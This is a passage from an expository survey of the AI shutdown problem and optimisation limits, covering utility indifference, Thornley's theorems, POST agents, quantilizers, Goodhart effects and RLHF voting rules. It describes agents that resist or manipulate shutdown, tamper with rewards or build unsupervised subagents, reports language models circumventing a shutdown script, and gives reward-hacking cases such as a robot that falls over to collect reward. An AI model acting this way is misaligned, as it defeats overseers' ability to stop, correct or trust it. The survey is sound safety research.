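The correction can also make the agent press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. If the button is then not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so U_N is 10, and f makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely and will shut the agent down half the time. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads.

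| Desideratum | Utility indifference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down after a press | met | f doesn't affect the final choice |
| 2. Doesn't prevent a press | failed | it removes whatever would cause a press after good news |
| 3. Doesn't cause a press | failed | it arranges a press after bad news |
| 4. Builds only obedient subagents | failed | it won't pay anything for their obedience |
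| 5. Otherwise maximises U_N | met on one reading | it acts as if nobody will press the button |

These failures have different causes. The coin problem comes from the formula, which treats "no press" as evidence about the coin even when the agent itself has created the correlation between them. Evidential decision theory makes a similar mistake about smoking and the lesion. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem.

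The problem with the wire comes from the desiderata. If "otherwise maximises U_N" means that the agent acts exactly as a U_N-maximiser would until someone presses the button, no utility function can make it give up any U_N to make a repair, so desiderata 4 and 5 conflict. The programmers presumably want the agent to give up a little of U_N to keep the button working, but the desiderata don't specify how much. Soares and colleagues point out that it shouldn't do so "at all costs", because it might use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

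None of this proves that every utility function must fail. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for utility maximisers and proves, in a mathematical model of such agents, that it works in a large set of universes without hostile forces. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key parts, which utility indifference does not provide. Armstrong's own version also avoids neglecting subagents, but according to Soares and colleagues, it leads the agent to take bad gambles as if it had false beliefs.

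U_S is also hard to write. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button, stopping every crane at once may be dangerous, but making the site safe could keep parts of the agent running for days. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt represent the agent's decision to obey separately from whether the agent and its subagents have actually shut down, so an agent that obeys while its cranes keep moving hasn't shut down. They count the problem as solved if the expected result for people is no worse than zero, which is a lower standard than maximising U_N.

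Some researchers reject desideratum 3. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the final goal of shutting itself down. If the agent learned to escape human control and could reach its off-button, it would press the button instead of doing harm. Vincent Conitzer made a similar proposal in March 2026, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how the law should treat such systems. If the agent can't reach the button, the danger that Soares and colleagues described remains, because threatening people might be the quickest way to get them to press it.

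### Thornley's theorems

The 2015 results concern agents that maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved similar results for a wider class of agents. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to avoid preventing or causing a press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. He does not require the agent to repair the button or to make any subagents it builds obedient.

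He considers an agent that can prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or cause it to be pressed. For example, these actions might make the probability of a press 0, 0.1 and 1, respectively. They change nothing else. He then assumes six conditions.

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to choose now.
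- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent.
- Transitivity: the same axiom as in expected utility theory.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X instead of Y.

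An agent that meets these conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what happens when it is pressed. The proof uses the fact that the agent doesn't mind having interfered. It therefore values continuing to run equally whichever action led to it, and the same is true of shutting down. Since the actions differ only in the probability of a press, the agent picks the one that makes its preferred result most likely.

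An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result. But Thornley shows that preferences about the button are hard to avoid if the agent satisfies completeness, the axiom that it can rank any two options or find them equally good. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long and can yield zero to five facts, and among runs of the same length it prefers more facts. If it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, completeness makes this an exact tie. A short run with four facts beats the short run with three, so it must also beat the long run with two. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

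Thornley's last theorem, which also assumes completeness, shows that the more patient an agent is, the less it will be deterred by the time and energy needed to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose that an agent would give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and that an extra day without discoveries is worth nothing to it. It must then prefer discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and shutting down before tomorrow, so it would be willing to spend all of today preventing the shutdown. Making the agent less patient would reduce how much it would sacrifice, but would also make it less useful.

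### Which condition to give up

Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for solutions, since an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Violating Backward Induction or Better Chances would probably make the agent useless. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, but it has the problems listed in the table.

Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley objects that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. It could still build a decoy button or persuade people not to press the real one. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent has an unusually good chance to achieve its goals. In the 2024 paper, he finds no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would keep it shutdownable,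 but he mentions that he is exploring agents that violate completeness. In an earlier forum post, also called *The shutdown problem*, he explains that he looks for suitable preferences because denying capable agents every means of resisting would be difficult and costly.

*The Law of Stop* interprets the research on corrigibility as showing that nothing inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop. This reading is too strong, because Thornley's theorems do not rule out a design that violates one of their conditions. The paper's recommendation, to rely on permissions and outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation, is reasonable even if such a design exists.

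In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's model leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent may prefer running to shutting down, but prefer shutting down once asked. If it cares about people's wishes, a history in which it disobeys a request is worse than one in which it obeys.

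A shutdown request is also evidence that continuing could be harmful. Suppose an agent concludes from the request that continuing has a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. If continuing is otherwise worth 10, its expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so shutting down is better.

Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that AI systems would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe. But his reply assumes that the agent cares about disasters or about what people want. The shutdown button is meant for cases in which the designers have got the agent's goal wrong. If an agent wanted only to collect dirt, nothing it learned from a request to stop would give it a reason to do so.

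Experiments with language models are inconclusive. Thorstad reports a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions asked them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

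A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions also explained how to shut down. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) may make testing easier, since it offers a way to turn any trajectory (a record of an agent's actions) into a shutdown test.

### Agents with no preference about length

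*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness by adopting a condition called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in a long run, and five to four in a short run, but it would have no preference between any long run and any short one. It would still have no preference if one of the runs gained an extra fact, whereas an extra fact would break a tie. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

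Such an agent would not disable the button in our example. If it runs to the end, it gets 10 by leaving the button alone and 9.5 by disabling it. The only advantage of disabling the button is that a long run becomes more likely, and the agent ignores that.

By the same reasoning, the agent wouldn't give up 0.01 to repair the wire. This is a failure by the 2015 list but not by Thornley's shorter one. One defence of the shorter list is that an agent that won't give up anything to avoid shutdown also won't give up anything to hide a disobedient subagent, so people would have a better chance of noticing and stopping the subagent.

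Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a training method for such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents*. As Thorstad describes it, their agents move around a grid collecting coins, and they can press a button that delays the end of the game. The training method reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. Cullen and her co-authors then measure two things:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l),

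Usefulness = Σ P(l) · C(l) / C*(l).

P(l) is the probability that the game has length l, C(l) is the average number of coins the agent collects in games of that length, and C*(l) is the highest average any policy could achieve in those games. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a Neutrality of 1. One that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

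Thorstad objects that an agent can have a high Usefulness score and still collect far fewer coins than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long game gets two coins and a neutral agent gets 1.5 on average, but both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5, and both scores would still be 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Their results therefore show that agents can learn to be competent at each length, but not that they remain competent when a job needs more time.

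Neutral agents also press the delay button in about half of these games. A POST agent would leave a real shutdown button alone only because interfering with it uses up resources. Interfering may usually take some time and energy, but the proposal gives an agent no reason to leave the button alone when interfering uses no resources.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps all five desiderata from 2015 and gives the agent five objectives in order of priority. He first considers agents that maximise a single reward. In his environments, the agent can turn itself off and get 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. Some catastrophes also bring a positive reward by mistake. He concludes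 that no single reward function can meet all five desiderata in every environment of this kind.

In his alternative, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it or switch the agent off. Its objectives, from most to least important, are

1. U₁, deference: 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or for turning itself off;
2. U₂, switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works;
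3. U₃, truthfulness: 1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise;
4. U₄, low impact: a version of Turner's attainable utility penalty, between −1 and 0;
5. U₅, the task: a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. Nayebi chooses the weights α so that success on a lower objective can't make up for failure on a higher one. Let B = 10 and let the weights be 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 2 × 100 = 200 points. The most it could gain from truthfulness, impact and the task together is 2 × 60 + 50 + 2 × 10 = 190, so it waits. This only works because the task utility has a limit, and if the task could bring 1,000 points, the agent might not wait.

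A weighted sum is still a single number, so Nayebi's agent also has a single objective. If his tampering action could replace this sum with a large enough constant, an agent that cared enough about the future would have the same reason to tamper. The impossibility result therefore counts against rewards that an agent can overwrite and reward functions that misjudge catastrophes, but it doesn't show that a single objective is the problem.

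The design meets some desiderata partly by assumption. The rules of the game guarantee that the agent shuts down when a person chooses "off", so the deference objective only has to make the agent wait for the person's choice. Subagents are obedient because Nayebi defines the action that creates them as copying the agent's values. He recognises that attackers could change those values, and proves that no program can determine in general whether an altered agent will ever misbehave, whatever its objective. He also shows that an efficient test is possible over a limited number of steps.

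His guarantee for more than one round covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The agent multiplies the value of each later round by a discount γ, and the proof requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, which means γ must be less than 1/9. Larger weights don't help because they also increase M. The design is meant to satisfy every desideratum, but it still has Thornley's trade-off between patience and safety.

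Another option is to make each objective infinitely more important than the next. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for utilities like this, so that no amount of success at the task could justify blocking a shutdown. Designers would then not have to calculate weights or limit the task utility. But an agent whose top priority is to minimise the chance of blocking a shutdown may be as useless as the taxi that never leaves the garage.

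## Agents that meet targets instead of maximising

Nayebi's agent, like most others proposed for the shutdown problem, still maximises something. Another approach is to give the agent a target that would be good enough and let it stop once it meets that target. The agent then chooses its actions by a standard of adequacy, the kind of standard people have so far used to judge designs and theories.

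The economist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in the 1950s and called it satisficing. Someone selling a house can't know every offer that might arrive, so they set a price and accept the first offer that reaches it. If good offers come easily, they raise the price, and if none come, they lower it. Simon argued that people satisfice because they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. AI researchers have a further reason to use targets, because the agent's score may be wrong, and the option with the highest score may be the one where the score is most wrong.

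### When the highest score is a bad choice

Errors in the score don't always make maximising a mistake. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and both are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is value. The highest of 10,000 scores averages about 5.4, so the option with that score has an average value of about 2.7. Picking at random from the top tenth gives an average score of 2.5 and a much lower average value of 1.2.

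If the values stay the same but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, then one option in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Among 10,000 options, the largest error is typically about 120 and the next largest about 80, while nearly all the values lie between −3 and 3. The option with the largest error therefore gets the highest score, almost regardless of its value.

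| How the agent chooses among 10,000 options | Average value, normal errors | Average value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Random pick from all of them | 0 | 0 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about when the gain disappears. Let V be the value and X the error, independent of each other, and let V have a finite mean. As the bar t rises, the expected value of the options that score at least t falls back to the average of all options,

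E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V],

if two conditions hold. The error must be subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂. Roughly, when two errors add up to something huge, only one of them is huge. Very high values must also be much rarer than very large errors, so that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1. If instead P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0, as it does for normal errors, and V has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as the bar rises.

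The theorem covers every option that meets the threshold, so it also applies to a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A satisficer with a high threshold does as badly as a maximiser. With the heavy-tailed errors above, the average value is 0.7 when the threshold admits the top tenth of options, 0.2 when it admits the top hundredth, and 0.02 when it is set at 100.

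Thin-tailed errors aren't enough if the errors depend on an option's value. In one example, the scores of very good and very bad options are exact, while the scores of options with values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every option that scores above a high enough bar is then a mediocre one with a large positive error.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two models that score a chatbot's answers. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. But other researchers had found that optimising such scores too hard makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the value, a case their theorems about independent errors don't cover.

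### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that can do only a limited amount of harm, and the limit doesn't depend on the shape of the errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, needs a base distribution D of plans that its designers trust, such as the plans that human traders choose. It ranks the plans by its utility function U, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that part at random. Suppose people choose among four plans, and q = 0.2.

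| Plan | Profit | Chosen by people | Chosen by the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold bonds | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| Buy shares | 3 | 30% | 50% |
| Trade actively | 5 | 9% | 45% |
| Corner the market | 50 | 1% | 5% |

The top fifth of the distribution contains all of the last two plans, which make up 10%, and enough of "buy shares" to supply the other 10%. Dividing each plan's share of that fifth by 0.2 gives the last column. If several plans tie at the cutoff, the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under D.

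Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. Plans above the edge get exactly D(a)/q, plans at the edge get at most that, and the rest get 0. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, whether or not the designers know about it,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c] / q.

The quantilizer's expected damage is therefore at most 1/q times that of people's own choices. If cornering the market does 100 units of damage and the other plans do none, the expected damage is 1 from people, 5 from the quantilizer (exactly the limit) and 100 from a maximiser.

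*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that no other rule has a better worst case than quantilization when designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most k when people choose. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the plan whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to people's choices. A quantilizer raises the probabilities of all its favoured plans by the same factor, 1/q, so its expected utility after subtracting the hidden cost is at least E_Q[U] − k/q, where E_Q[U] is its expected utility before the subtraction.

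Quantilizing isn't always better than copying people. In the example, the quantilizer earns an average of 6.25 and causes 5 of damage, for a net 1.25, while people earn 2.45 and cause 1, for a net 1.45. The guarantee also requires a limit on hidden benefits. If the base distribution contains large hidden harms and equally large hidden benefits, they cancel out when people choose, but the quantilizer may multiply the harms and drop the benefits. Carey proves that without a limit on hidden benefits, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee.

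His experiments also had mixed results. He gave agents misleading rewards in three computer games and trained the quantilizers on the best-scoring human demonstrations. The maximisers exploited the rewards in all three games. One was meant to make a simulated robot hop but was rewarded for leaning forward, so it made the robot fall over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game, but they clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when they used the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

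The larger problem is finding a distribution to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. This is safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple, but the paper then asks where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is an obvious source for tasks that people already do. For a task that nobody can do, such as designing a new kind of reactor, even the top thousandth of human plans may contain nothing that works, and a smaller q weakens the guarantee.

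Repeated choices also weaken it. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under D. Designers can avoid this by applying q once to whole plans, but then the agent has far more possibilities to rank.

### Passing a target from step to step

A quantilizer still ranks plans by a score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities without trying to raise any of them. The designer specifies an aspiration set, the set of all acceptable expected totals. It must be convex, so that any mixture of two acceptable totals is also acceptable.

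Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task. For every state s, it calculates V(s), the set of all expected totals it could still achieve from there, and for every action a, the corresponding set Q(s, a). It then alternates between two steps.

1. In state s with aspiration set E, it chooses a probability p(a) for each action and a smaller target Eₐ inside Q(s, a), so that the average Σ p(a) · Eₐ lies inside E. It then draws an action.
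2. For that action, it chooses a target E_s′ inside V(s′) for each state s′ that might come next, so that Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (f + E_s′) lies inside Eₐ. Here f is what the step itself adds to the totals.

Suppose a robot has to buy fruit. Its owner accepts any expected number of pieces between 9 and 11, at an expected cost of no more than €8. The robot goes to a market stall that is well stocked half the time. On those days it can buy up to two crates of 10 pieces at €5 each. On other days the stall has only two bags of 4 pieces, at €4 each.

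The robot can't aim for 9 to 11 pieces every day, because it can get at most 8 on a bad day. It can instead aim for 12 to 14 pieces on good days, costing €6 to €7, and for 6 to 8 on bad days, costing €6 to €8. The averages of these targets run from 9 to 11 pieces and from €6 to €7.50, so they lie inside the original set. No single purchase gives 12 to 14 pieces on a good day, so the robot buys one crate with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.3, for an average of 13 pieces and €6.50. On a bad day it buys both bags, getting 8 pieces for €8. Overall, the expected result is 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 8 = 10.5 pieces for 0.5 × 6.50 + 0.5 × 8 = €7.25.

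Dima and colleagues prove that if the original target is achievable, the agent can always continue in this way and its expected totals will be acceptable. They assume there are finitely many states, the agent never returns to a state it has left, and it knows the probability of every result. If the robot's probabilities were wrong and the stall were well stocked only a tenth of the time, the robot would average 8.5 pieces and miss its target.

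The exact sets become complicated in larger problems, so the practical algorithm replaces each with a simpler shape inside it. With two quantities, the shape is a triangle whose corners are the expected results of three fixed policies. For each action it considers, the agent shifts a copy of its current target into the triangle and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, although Dima and colleagues have not proven a limit on how long it takes to find suitable corner policies.

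The guarantee applies to averages, so the fruit robot can meet it by bringing home 8, 10 or 20 pieces, even though the number is acceptable only 35% of the time. An owner who minds this can include the probability of an event among the quantities. If the robot may bring home 20 pieces at most 5% of the time, it can buy two crates on a tenth of the good days, and its average of 9.5 pieces is still acceptable.

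### Content to build a maximiser

*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an online forum post, describes an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and needs an expected total of only 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips. But it would also meet its target by building a second machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. A plain satisficer has no reason to avoid that plan, and may come across it early, since "make as many as you can" is a short instruction. If it also aims to be sure of meeting its targets in future, it has some reason to prefer the plan.

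An aspiration set can have an upper limit, such as an expected total between 9 and 11 paperclips. This rules out making a billion paperclips for certain, but it allows a one in 100 million chance of making a billion, because the expected total is then ten. The designer can forbid that by limiting the probability of a very large total. Even then, the agent might build a machine that guards its ten paperclips and counts them forever, because the target limits only the number of paperclips.

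The quantilizer handles this problem better. If the people in its base distribution would build such a machine in one plan out of a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in at most one out of 10 million. This protection comes from the base distribution, so a quantilizer that sampled from all possible computer programs wouldn't have it.

### What a target leaves open

Many different policies can meet the same target, and some may be terrible. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example that shows both this problem and the benefit of using a target. Suppose we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit us to combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. We start at x = y = 3, for a total of 6. An agent that maximises only happiness raises x to 4.25, which forces y down to 0 and reduces the total to 4.25.

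Unlike the maximiser, an agent with a target of x = 3.5 doesn't have to sacrifice beauty, though it may. Beauty can be anything from 0 to 3.12, so the total can be anything from 3.5, which is worse than what the maximiser achieved, to 6.62, which is almost the best possible.

Dima and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage. Their agent can use it to avoid side effects, stay close to a default policy, or keep away from states where a malfunction could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against maximising any of these criteria, and suggest using them only to make some actions more likely than others. They argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is plausible if most adequate actions are harmless, which depends on the target.

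A target can also be wrong, like the 500 grams a shift that the vacuum cleaner reached by spilling dirt. Lowering the target to 30 grams would remove the need to spill, but the designer would have to know how much dirt the robot could find without spilling any. A quantilizer trained on people's cleaning avoids this problem because its standard is relative to what people achieve. It would still favour the behaviour of the few people who spill dirt, copying it up to 1/q times as often as it occurs.

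Meeting targets instead of maximising can also reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation is unlikely to be worth the lost performance as a safety measure, because it restricts an agent's planning in every task, including those where the objective is fine. The paper considers it more promising to limit how far ahead an agent's training rewards it for planning. The objection holds when errors are normal, since picking from the top tenth then gave up more than half of the value, but with heavy-tailed errors it gave up nothing. A designer who doesn't know which case applies has to weigh a certain loss of performance against a possible disaster.

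### *Take Goodhart Seriously*

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation because nobody can know which case applies. They begin with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that optimises its objective. This assumption fails because no network can represent every function, the training data are a finite sample, and training stops before it finds the best network. The objective is also only a proxy, M, for the developers' true goal, G.

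Maier and colleagues then use results by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and co-authors about what happens to G among the models with the highest M. If G has heavier tails than the discrepancy M − G, optimisation remains useful. As the discrepancy's tails get heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Since nobody can write G down, nobody can measure these tails or find in advance the point where optimisation stops helping. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

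The argument is right that good results so far don't show that more optimisation is safe. *Embedded Agency* supports this point by noting that adversarial failures may not appear until optimisation is powerful. But Maier and colleagues also call the harmful case a "plausible default" on thin evidence. They acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions. They expect heavy tails because a proxy leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained, which makes large discrepancies possible but doesn't show how common they are.

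Only some failures of the Objective Satisfaction Assumption increase the danger. Unrepresentative data widen the gap between M and G, but a training process that stops short of the best network optimises M less strongly, which is what Maier and colleagues recommend.

Their conclusion also doesn't say where the breaking point is, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a given margin is wide enough. Neth considers stopping as soon as things get worse, which doesn't require knowing the breaking point in advance. He admits that the harm may come late or have other causes, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off. Taylor's bound doesn't depend on a breaking point, because it holds whatever the tails are. To apply it to training, though, developers would need a distribution of models they already trust, and could then optimise only within its top fraction q.

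### Searching for a proposal that passes

Researchers who search many proposals for one that satisfies a checklist are satisficers too. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is sound and always passes, while one unsound proposal in 100 passes by luck. Out of 100,000 proposals, 100 sound ones and 999 unsound ones pass, so about 9% of the passing proposals are sound.

A longer search doesn't lower that percentage, as long as the proposals come from the same source and the checklist stays the same. This is an advantage over picking the highest score, where a longer search also means stronger selection. But if all the proposals are unsound, a longer search makes it more likely that at least one passes. The chance rises from about 10% after ten proposals to about 95% after 300.

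Adding desiderata helps if each new one catches some of the unsound proposals that passed the others. Adding more of the same kind eventually stops helping if some flaw gets past all of them. If one unsound proposal in 1,000 has such a flaw, there are about as many of these as sound proposals, so sound proposals can't make up more than about half of those that pass, however many similar desiderata are added. Neth makes a related point about machine learning. Developers sometimes check a system against several proxies at once, but all the proxies can miss the same thing if nobody can measure it.

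Researchers also usually revise a proposal until it passes, rather than drawing proposals at random, and this makes the selection much stronger. If revision gets half of all unsound proposals through, only about one in 500 of those that pass is sound. Shah did this deliberately when he added 2 to an impact penalty, which produced a useless measure that met nearly all the criteria on Turner's list.

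One protection is to keep some desiderata out of the search. Garrabrant and colleagues built only two desiderata into their algorithm and proved its other properties afterwards. Those properties are better evidence than if the researchers had adjusted the algorithm to obtain each one, though they may still have been selective about which result to publish. People can also examine a proposal that passes and add a desideratum if they dislike what they find. Critics call this moving the goalposts when it is done to tests of machine intelligence. Neth argues that it is often reasonable, because a test is only a proxy for intelligence and people can learn what the test left out from a system that passes without being intelligent.

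## Language models: axioms for training losses and criteria used as rewards

Researchers check whether the objective functions used to train language models satisfy desiderata, much as they did with utility functions for shutdown. Developers also turn desiderata into objectives. They write criteria for what a good answer should contain, have another model check which criteria an answer meets, and reward the model being trained for each one.

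### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), to their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring y to y′ depends only on the gap between the scores:

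P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

If three quarters of annotators prefer y to the other response, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss that adds log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) for every comparison. When the rejected response has the higher score, a larger gap adds more to the loss.

The developers then train the language model to maximise its expected reward minus λ times a measure of how far its answers have drifted from those of the original model, known as the reference model. At the exact optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to

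π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable if some annotators miss an arithmetic error. But if they disagree because they have different values, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote, and we can judge the voting rule by the axioms of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

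### A majority that loses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of a majority.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. If the three colours start out equally likely and λ = 0.1, red's small lead over blue is enough for the trained model to answer "red" more than 95% of the time.

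Red wins because, when each answer can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, each person gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The result violates majority consistency, the axiom that an answer ranked first by most people should win. If we remove green, which nobody ranks first, blue beats red by three votes to two.

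Violating majority consistency is not clearly a fault. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. The effect of green is harder to defend. A language model can produce any number of near-identical answers, so the winner may depend on how many paraphrases of each answer the developers happened to sample. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues show that reweighting the comparisons in the loss can prevent this.

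To remove noise, many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this also changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Under that rule, Blue would win.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob green over red over blue, and Carla blue over green over red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so no set of scores can agree with every majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, if their preferences can take any form.

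Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the reward with a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other random choice beats by majority vote on average. This lottery gives each colour a probability of one third in the cycle and always picks blue in the example with five people. They prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this rule.

### An answer that everyone prefers

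The Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous preferences if each answer can have any score. But a reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the case in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They test the fit with two axioms:

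- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some weighted sum ranks every pair of answers as the majority does, the fitted reward gives that ranking.

A small variant of their construction has four answers and two features.

| Answer | Length (hundreds of words) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
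| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.99 | 1.005 |

Two thirds of annotators give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3, so they rank A first, then B, D and C. The rest want answers to be as short as possible and rank D first, then C, B and A. Everyone prefers D to C.

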